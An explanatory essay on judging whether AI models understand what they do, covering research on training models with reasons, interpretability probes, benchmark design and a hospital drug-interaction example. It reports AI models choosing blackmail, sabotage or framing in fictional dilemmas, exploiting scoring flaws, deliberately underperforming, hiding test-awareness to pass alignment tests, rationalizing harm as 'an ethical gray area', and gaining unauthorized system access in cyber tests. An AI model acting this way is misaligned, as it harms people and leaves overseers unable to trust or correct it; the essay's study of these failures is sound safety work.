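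Of the usual signs of understanding, patterned error is the one an AI system is least likely to pick up by imitating human explanations. Textbooks contain correct explanations, but few show how one person's mistakes all follow from the same simplification. If a system's errors do follow from one simplification, that is some evidence that it has a stable internal model. The incoherence test partly checks for this, because someone who believes haikus have a 5-8-5 pattern will both write and accept such haikus. But shortcuts produce patterns too. The three recurring types of error that the ARC Prize Foundation found in 160 runs of the ARC-AGI-3 games therefore don't by themselves show that either model tested had a simplified understanding of the games. Whatever causes a pattern, people who rely on the system can use it to avoid the cases where the errors occur. However, a capable system may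 make too few mistakes for anyone to see a pattern before it makes a serious one.

Showing all five signs at once may also be easier for a model than for a person. Suppose that a model that understands a subject shows each sign 95% of the time, and one that doesn't shows each 80% of the time. If the signs were independent, showing all five would raise the probability of understanding from 50% to

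0.95⁵ / (0.95⁵ + 0.80⁵) ≈ 0.70

But if a model that doesn't understand produces all five signs from the same human writing, it will tend to show all of them or none. In the extreme case, all five are no stronger evidence than one, and the probability stays near 54%. A tester therefore learns more from one question that such a model would probably fail than from five that it would probably pass.

### Competence and aims

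None of the five signs is evidence of what a system is trying to achieve. An accountant who understands tax law can explain it, predict which claims the tax office will question and handle the most unusual accounts. He can also use that understanding to steal from his clients, and it will help him succeed where a less skilled thief would fail. When people choose an accountant or a doctor, professional rules and the threat of punishment reduce this worry. People may therefore say they trust someone's understanding when they are also relying on that person's honesty.

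An AI model's understanding and its aims need separate evidence. A model that finds and exploits a flaw in the way its developers score a task may understand both the task and the scoring very well. Its aims could also distort the signs of understanding. A system with a reason to appear less capable could give wrong answers on purpose, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on deliberate underperformance. A model may also give an excellent explanation of why it shouldn't cheat and then cheat, so explaining a rule well doesn't show that it will obey the rule.

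## Does teaching the reasons behind a rule make behaviour more robust?

Learning the reasons for a rule could make a model more likely to follow it. Most of the evidence has come from systems that were already trained, so it can't easily show whether understanding causes robust competence or just accompanies it. Researchers can test this more directly by teaching one copy of a learner how to act in a set of cases, teaching another copy the reasons as well, and comparing the two in unfamiliar situations. If an internal model helps a learner work out new cases, the second copy should do better, especially in the cases least like those used in training.

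### People who explain as they learn

Michelene Chi and colleagues (1989), in *Self-Explanations*, recorded students as they studied worked examples in mechanics. Those who later solved more problems had explained more of the steps to themselves. But good students may simply explain more, so in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi and colleagues had one group of eighth-graders explain each sentence of a text about the circulatory system, while another group read the text twice. The group that explained learned more and had a clear advantage on harder questions, whose answers the text didn't state.

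In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) had participants study drawings of eight robots from two categories. Body shape indicated the correct category for six of the robots, and foot shape did so for all eight. Participants who had to explain why each robot belonged to its category discovered the rule about feet more often than those who had to describe the robots.

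Explaining can also impair learning. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder used categories where a pattern fitted most members but not all, so learners had to memorize the exceptions. Those who explained did worse because they kept applying the pattern to the exceptions. Explaining seems to make people look for broad patterns, which helps only if the subject has them.

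In these experiments, people had to come up with the explanations themselves. A developer who writes correct reasons into the training data reduces the risk that the learner will settle on a false pattern, but the learner may also miss whatever people gain from working out the reasons on their own.

### Agents that predict explanations

In *Tell Me Why!*, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) tried something similar with simulated agents. Each agent saw several objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. In one experiment, the odd object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by attending to any one of the three. Some agents also had to predict a short explanation of each result, which mentioned only one feature, such as shape.

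The researchers then separated the features, so that one object had the odd colour, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape tended to choose the odd shape, even though they received no explanations during the test. The rewards in training had been identical, so the explanations had changed which rule the agents learned.

This is good causal evidence that training on explanations can affect generalization. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because an explanation that mentions shape also shows the agent which feature to use. A label reading "shape" might have had much of the same effect.

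### Teaching Claude why

The fullest recent test examines how a language model behaves when it could benefit from doing harm. In one fictional dilemma, a model handles a company's email, which shows that an employee is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. The model could use the affair to blackmail him. In other dilemmas, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in an average of 22% of cases across these three kinds of dilemma.

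*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of reducing this rate. The researchers first tried training the model on dilemmas much like those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of these dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate only to 15%.

They then improved the responses by giving the model an extra instruction while generating the transcripts, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty. With this instruction, the model made the same decisions as before but wrote more about the ethical reasons for them. Training on these transcripts, with the instruction removed, reduced the rate to 3%.

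In another dataset, users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, and the AI faced none itself. In one transcript, a security engineer for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval, although an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to recommend a number, asks what caused the earlier failure, and suggests automating only the actions that are easy to reverse. This dataset worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas for the AI, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

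| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens | Harmful choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good decisions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good decisions with fuller reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with fuller reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 3 million | 19% |

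The most useful comparison is between 15% and 3%, because the training data contained good decisions in both cases. Good decisions alone reduced the rate by 7 percentage points, and the fuller reasons reduced it by another 12. The result was similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

The last row shows what happened when the advice was produced without one step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the advice barely helped, although the users' questions were the same, so discussing ethical problems was not enough. But the rewriting could have changed the advice itself as well as the reasons given for it, which makes this comparison harder to interpret.

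### What the separate audits found

Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated assessment of many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment, and the model trained on advice did best overall. A developer who looked only at the original test would have thought the advice model and the model trained on 85 million tokens of dilemmas were equally safe.

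This supports the idea that a high score can come from learning something narrow. It also complicates the argument for teaching reasons, because the 85-million-token dataset seems to have included the fuller reasons too. If so, reasons attached to one kind of case did not carry over to very different cases. The training that worked gave reasons across a wider range of problems, and gave them as advice to somebody else.

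The researchers then tried teaching the constitution more directly. They trained models on generated documents about it, written in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents weren't about blackmail. (These figures cover only blackmail and come from models at an earlier stage of training, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.) The benefit lasted through later training with rewards.

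A model might simply memorize such documents. To check, Kutasov and colleagues compared how well different models recalled facts about the constitution with how they behaved. Models with better recall also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. This makes pure memorization unlikely, but training on more documents could have improved each of the three results for a different reason.

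### How far the benefit extends

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, gave a much less encouraging summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

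The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found the same narrowness when they trained on dilemmas like those in the test. But by the time of Lindsey's statement, Anthropic had been using its improved methods for several generations of models, so the statement is a reason to doubt that the better audit results extend to most situations a model encounters.

Models have also behaved badly outside fictional dilemmas. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off some safeguards for these tests. It blames the incidents partly on its own security and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Without a comparison group, these incidents can't show whether training on reasons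 had failed or had prevented something worse.

Motivated reasoning is a particular problem for this approach, because someone who knows what a rule is for can also argue that it doesn't apply in the current case. In one blackmail transcript from before the extra training, the model recognized that using the affair could count as blackmail, but called this "an ethical gray area", cited the high stakes, and went ahead. A rule taught without reasons is harder to argue around, but it gives no guidance in cases its wording doesn't cover.

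OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, also explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. The company is exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter. A second leading developer therefore finds the idea promising, but this isn't evidence that the methods work.

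### Other explanations for the improvement

More varied training data could produce some of the same benefits without teaching any reasons. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with conversations in which users made harmful requests. They kept the requests the same but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools. The tools were never useful. Models trained on a mixture that included these conversations improved faster on the fictional dilemmas.

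In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that improved a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in separate audits. So training aimed at tests can generalize, perhaps because it is harder to pass several tests with one narrow trick. But variety doesn't easily explain the fall from 15% to 3%, because both sets of transcripts came from the same kind of dilemma.

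Another possibility is that the model learned to play a character, or persona. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If its good behaviour had depended on understanding why sabotage is wrong, the name shouldn't have mattered. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when a dilemma falls outside the model's safety training, the model treats it as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AIs do in science fiction.

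The success of the stories fits this explanation. Many showed characters setting boundaries or staying calm in ordinary difficult conversations, so they may have changed the model's expectations of an AI character rather than taught it anything about blackmail. But the stories also narrated the characters' reasons, so their success doesn't show whether persona or understanding was responsible. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

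A persona can still make behaviour robust, just as a person of good character may act well in many situations without being able to say why. But a model that relies on a persona may go wrong when someone asks it to play a different character, whereas a persuasive but bad argument may mislead a model that relies on reasons.

The training data may also have resembled the test more than it seems. The advice transcripts look very different from the dilemmas, but the researchers who created them started with a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and had Claude derive principles and scenarios from it. In many of the conversations, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, which is also the choice the AI faces in the test. The difference in form makes copying less likely, but the subjects were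 still related.

A model may also learn to recognize the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas, had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on the company's existing alignment tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was mainly because the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The true rate may be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed its awareness of being tested.

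### What would have to change inside the model

Nobody has yet shown which of these explanations is right, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work. We can't tell from a model's stated reasons, because training on reasons teaches a model to write them. In the advice experiments, "reasoning" meant the explanation the model gave the user, and the models did no separate private reasoning.

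Suppose a model now refuses to blackmail Kyle. If it refuses because it understands what is wrong with blackmail, something in the network should represent that the plan works by threatening a person. This representation should also be active in other dilemmas that involve threats, even if they have nothing to do with email or affairs, and inactive when someone mentions an affair harmlessly. Weakening it should remove the model's objection to threatening Kyle but not its objection to falsifying data.

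Researchers would need to change the representations that the other explanations depend on in the same way. If the refusal disappears when the model no longer represents itself as Claude, it rested mainly on the persona. If it disappears when the model no longer represents the situation as a test, the training mostly taught the model to pass tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning activations into readable text. It revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented its situation as a test when its output didn't mention one. The method's training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers also checked their findings with other methods.

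Comparing the network before and after training would also help. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this unit by unit for several models. They found that further training tends to reuse functions the units already had, and that most methods they tested for removing dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead. Claude Sonnet 4 could already recognize blackmail before the extra training, so teaching it reasons may not have given it any new moral knowledge. The training may instead have made its existing knowledge affect its behaviour, and a similar comparison could show whether the two were already connected.

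## How can tests and interpretability be combined to judge understanding?

Suppose a hospital wants a model that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. A supplier says, "This model understands drug interactions," and offers as evidence a high test score and a study of the network's internal activity. Chen and colleagues recommend checking such a claim in five steps: fix the system, fix the target, choose a sense of "understands", match the claim to the evidence, and only then state it.

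### One claim in five steps

The drug simvastatin lowers cholesterol. The enzyme CYP3A4 breaks it down in the body, and the antibiotic clarithromycin blocks this enzyme. A patient who takes both drugs can build up enough simvastatin to damage the muscles.

The hospital has to decide what "this model" refers to. It could be the network alone, the network with a database of drug interactions, or both with a pharmacist who checks the warnings. If the supplier ran its test with the database, the score is poor evidence about the network alone. Suppose the hospital cares about the network alone, because the network will have to deal with drugs that the database doesn't yet cover.

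The subject the system is supposed to understand is just as open to interpretation. "Drug interactions" might mean the pairs in a standard reference list, how one drug changes the effect of another, or what will happen to a particular patient. Someone who takes nine drugs is taking 36 pairs. Even if the reference list covers them all, it may not cover what three of the drugs do together.

For the third step, Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who argue about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One cites its internal representations, another its test results, another its history, and the last a theory about whether it experiences anxiety. They will talk past one another until they say what they mean by understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that the best account of understanding depends on what the system is for. An ability-based account suits a tool, while a model-based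 account suits a system that people study to learn from it. For an AI therapist or companion, history and experience may matter more. The hospital wants a tool, so it can adopt an ability-based account and use internal evidence to help predict how far the ability extends.

The fourth step matters most. Suppose the supplier's model scored 95% on 1,000 yes-or-no questions from a public reference list, and the supplier's internal study used a probe that could predict from the network's activations whether a drug blocks CYP3A4. The model could have memorized the list, and the probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The hospital can therefore ask for more evidence or narrow the claim.

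Chen and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-4, whose top-10% score on the American bar exam may not reflect the experience and abilities it would in a law student. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. If suppliers train their models to do well on the reference list, the score becomes weaker evidence of anything else.

In the fifth step, the hospital can make only a modest claim, that this model can usually tell without a database whether two drugs on the public list interact. With better evidence, the hospital might later be able to say that the model understands how CYP3A4 affects drug levels. It would have to repeat the fourth step each time the evidence changed.

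### Tests with three levels of question

To get that better evidence, the hospital could use questions designed around a theory of understanding. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to write them, building on co-author Henk de Regt's account of intelligible theories. It treats understanding as an ability and argues that testers should assess machines as teachers assess students, by what they can do.

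The test uses three kinds of question: what-questions about facts, why-questions that call for an explanation, and what-if questions.

| Level | Example | What a correct answer shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Which enzyme breaks down simvastatin? | The system can find the fact | Whether it can do anything with the fact |
| Why | Why is clarithromycin more dangerous with simvastatin than with rosuvastatin? | It can give an explanation that fits the contrast | Whether it copied the explanation |
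| What if | What if the doctor had prescribed azithromycin instead? | It can apply the explanation to a changed case | Whether it can do so for other enzymes and patients |

Rosuvastatin also lowers cholesterol, but CYP3A4 plays little part in breaking it down. Azithromycin is closely related to clarithromycin but hardly affects the enzyme, so using it instead removes most of the danger. A system that relied on the shared ending "-thromycin" would miss this difference.

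Barman and colleagues recommend why-questions that make a comparison, because a tester can vary what is compared and so make the answer harder to look up. They also distinguish two kinds of what-if question, with a weight on a spring as their example. One kind changes a quantity that is already in the model. The time the weight takes to bob down and up again is

T = 2π√(m / k)

where m is its mass and k is the stiffness of the spring, so a spring four times as stiff halves the time. The other kind brings in something from outside, such as the spring breaking. The formula has no term for this, so a system has to know when the formula stops applying. That makes the second kind more informative about robust competence.

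One might object that what-if questions are enough, since a system that can answer them can presumably answer the others. Barman and colleagues reply that the lower levels show how far a system has got if it can't yet answer what-if questions. This is a good reason to report each level separately, but they also suggest combining the answers into a weighted score, which could hide the differences. Suppose the three levels count once, twice and three times. A system that gets 100%, 70% and 40% has a total of

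(1 × 100 + 2 × 70 + 3 × 40) / 6 = 60

and so does one that gets 60% at every level. The second is much better at what-if questions, and would probably be the better choice for unusual patients.

Barman and colleagues want each scientific community to write its own questions, keep the answers off the internet, and contribute them to a shared Scientific Understanding Benchmark. Their paper sets out the design and reports no results. They acknowledge that it's hard to say what score would be enough, and that the wording of a prompt can affect the answers. Scientists could include some what-if questions that nobody can answer yet, record a model's answers, and mark them once the experiments are done.

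Mario Krenn and colleagues had earlier proposed a different test in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). An AI teaches a theory to a student, and a referee then questions both. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the AI counts as understanding the theory. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher may have a bad student, and that a teacher and student who are equally wrong would pass. They would instead test the student before and after the lessons, with different questions, and test the teacher separately.

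### Can internal activity warn of a wrong answer?

Even a very good test gives the hospital only an average. If a model gets 96% of questions right, the score doesn't show which of its future answers will be wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a model's internal activity can help predict this. They used five tasks, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model.

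In one task, the model has to say whether the price of an item lies between two limits. Earlier research had found that a language model solves this problem in two parts, roughly as follows:

answer = (price is above the lower limit) and (price is below the upper limit)

Huang and colleagues call their best method counterfactual simulation. Suppose the model has just said that an item costing $7 lies between $5 and $10, and we want to know whether to trust it. The method works like this:

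1. Copy the activity that represents one of the two parts, such as "below the upper limit".
2. Insert it into the network while the network processes another question that it is known to answer correctly, such as whether $12 lies between $5 and $10.
3. Work out what the answer should now be. Since $12 is above the lower limit and the inserted activity stands for "below the upper limit", it should change from no to yes.
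4. Repeat this with many other questions. The more often the network gives the expected answer, the more likely it is that its answer about the $7 item was right.

The researchers compared this with two common alternatives. One was the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to its own words. The other was a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. They then changed the questions in ways that shouldn't affect the correct answers but made the model less accurate. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For confidence, the table shows the best version they tried.

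| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, with another currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Working out which person a sentence refers to, with names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, with other examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
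| Multiple-choice exam questions, with distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction to withhold knowledge of Harry Potter, with longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested, improving on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. On price questions in the familiar format, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. But changing the currency format reduced the probe's score to 0.63, apparently because it had learned a shortcut of its own. An evaluator who compared the two methods only on familiar questions would have wrongly chosen the probe.

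These results are good evidence that internal activity can provide information that confidence and test scores don't, but the method needs a correct hypothesis about how the model solves the task. For the exam questions, which cover 57 subjects, the researchers knew little more than that all were multiple-choice, and the advantage was small. They also found that some activity in early layers strongly affected the answer but was a poor guide to whether the answer was right, perhaps because the model gets the early steps right even when it makes a mistake later.

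They tested the methods on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, whereas in practice wrong answers are usually rarer. Suppose 9% of a model's answers are wrong, and a warning system flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 72 wrong ones and 182 right ones, so only 28% of its warnings are justified. It would still be useful, because only 18 of the 746 answers it doesn't flag (2.4%) are wrong, compared with 9% overall.

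### Can internal activity reveal which rule a network learned?

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict the behaviour of whole networks. They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Let o(j) be the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing ones. For a string of n symbols, a network could learn either of two rules:

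counting rule: o(n) = c(n)

nesting rule: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

Every string in the training data satisfied both rules or neither. All 270 networks got at least 99% of such strings right, so their scores didn't show which rule each had learned. The rules give different results for strings like "())(", which has two of each symbol but closes a parenthesis that was never opened. When tested on 1,000 strings of this kind, some networks accepted every one and others rejected nearly all.

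Another 18 networks accepted unfamiliar strings whenever the first symbol was an opening parenthesis, which neither rule predicts. No test on familiar strings would have revealed this behavior, since the networks couldn't have behaved this way on those strings and still scored 99%. Li and colleagues suspect that the behavior was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

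The researchers then looked at attention heads, the components that control how much a network draws on each earlier symbol. In some networks, a head distinguished positions where too many parentheses had been closed from other positions. The researchers identified these heads using only familiar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings, but only 68% of those that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

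To see whether this would work for networks they hadn't examined, Li and colleagues fitted predictors to some of the 270 and tested them on the rest. The table uses the same kind of ranking measure as before to show how well the predictors distinguish networks that follow the nesting rule from the others.

| Information used | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
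|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Only the network's size and a training setting (weight decay) | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside was therefore worth the effort only for networks with new settings. For other networks, knowing how the developers had built and trained the network was a better guide and took much less work.

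The heads did not always help the networks follow the rule. When the researchers made all heads spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of head became worse at following the nesting rule, but networks with another type became better. The second type was a reliable sign of the rule even though it interfered with it. In another experiment, 79 networks learned to turn English statements into questions. One attention pattern again helped predict which grammatical rule they would follow, but removing it made almost no difference.

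This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that the most reliable signals are the ones the model uses, but they compared answers from a single model, while Li and colleagues compared many networks trained on the same task. In that setting, a side effect of learning a rule can be a good sign of the rule, just as a rash can be a good sign of an infection without causing it, but someone first has to observe enough cases to know that the two go together. The hospital has only one model to judge and no similar models whose failures are already known, so it would do better to look for activity that the model uses.

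### What internal evidence can miss

A probe can find only what someone has trained it to look for. If the supplier's probe reads whether a drug blocks CYP3A4, it won't reveal that the model also responds to how alarming a drug's name sounds. A probe's label may also be wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and must choose a masculine or feminine form. One unit is active whenever the model chooses the masculine. If every doctor in the data is a man, the unit might represent either doctors or men, and only the first would mean that the model is biased. Sentences about women doctors could settle which it represents, but more data of the same kind can't.

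Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can serve as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and conclude that none yet meets all three standards. For example, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature associated with refusing requests, but it failed to carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues rate attention patterns worst, judging that they meet none of the standards. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this rating is too harsh for small networks, where attention did predict behaviour.

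Internal evidence also covers only a fraction of what a large model does. When Anthropic's researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The studies that predict behaviour best concern small tasks, such as those involving prices or parentheses, where researchers can write down the correct method in advance. Nobody can yet write down such a method for questions about a patient who takes nine drugs.

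### Should evaluators measure capabilities instead?

Given these difficulties, evaluators might do better to drop the word "understanding" and measure what models can do. They would still need an account of what a capability is. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried. One failure doesn't show that a model lacks a capability, since it may not have been trying to do what the tester had in mind, nor does one lucky success show that it has the capability.

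Measuring capabilities can work well without any look inside. In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022), researchers trained 100 versions of BERT to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative. The versions had similar accuracy on familiar reviews, but their results on tests of eight narrower capabilities were a strong guide to how well they did on other kinds of review. (Some versions did worse on new reviews if they were better at one of the eight, so a higher capability score was not always a good sign.)

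Evaluators can also learn from how a model works through a task, not just from whether its answer is right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines benchmarks that have become too easy for scores to distinguish the best models. Records of how the models worked through the tasks still contained evidence of their capability. In some subjects, the models' reasoning and tool use provided this evidence, but the messages they wrote did not.

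But a test of capabilities doesn't avoid the problem of untested cases. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that the same correct answers fit many descriptions. A model that passes a legal test may have a capability for legal reasoning, for answering questions about a text it has been given, or for recognizing patterns in familiar exam questions. Each description fits the model's answers on the test, but they lead to different predictions about how it would handle a client's new problem. More questions of the same kind won't show which description is right. Harding and Sharadin's "reliably" also covers untested cases, so evaluators need a reason to choose one description over another. Evidence about how the model gets its answers can provide one.

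Reynolds doesn't conclude that evaluators have to settle what a model understands. He proposes an audit of each step from a test result to a practical decision, which can go ahead whether or not anyone credits the model with a general capability. Two well-supported steps may fail to connect. Suppose the hospital's model misses 5% of dangerous combinations, and a separate study found that pharmacists catch 90% of prescribing errors. It is tempting to conclude that

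0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or 0.5% will get through. But if the pharmacists in that study were checking junior doctors' errors, they may be much worse at noticing a danger that a fluent model has overlooked. If they catch only half, 2.5% will get through. Reynolds gives a real case in which vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how the tools were built. An independent evaluation then found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

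So the hospital needs a trial with its own staff and patients to make the final decision, and the word "understanding" adds nothing to the result. The concept is more useful before the trial, when the hospital chooses which models to try and which patients to watch most closely, and afterwards, when a doctor prescribes a drug that the trial didn't include. The table separates the claims that the supplier combined in one sentence.

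| Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can recall known interactions | Correct answers on a random sample from the reference list, in varied wording | It fails when brand names replace the drugs' chemical names |
| It can explain interactions | Correct answers to comparative why-questions about pairs that textbooks don't discuss | It gives the same explanation for a pair that doesn't interact |
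| It can work out interactions it hasn't seen | Correct predictions for drugs approved after its training, given a description of how they work | Its answers follow a drug's name or family when the description points the other way |
| It uses an internal model of how enzymes affect drug levels | One representation of enzyme blocking that serves many drugs, and changes to it that alter the predictions as pharmacology requires | The changes have no effect, or they alter unrelated answers just as much |
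| Its internal activity gives warning of wrong answers | Warnings recorded before marking, on unfamiliar questions, that beat the model's own confidence | The advantage disappears with another hospital's records |
| Using it makes prescribing safer | A trial of the whole product with the doctors, pharmacists and patients who will use it | Staff miss its errors, or the supplier has changed the model since the trial |
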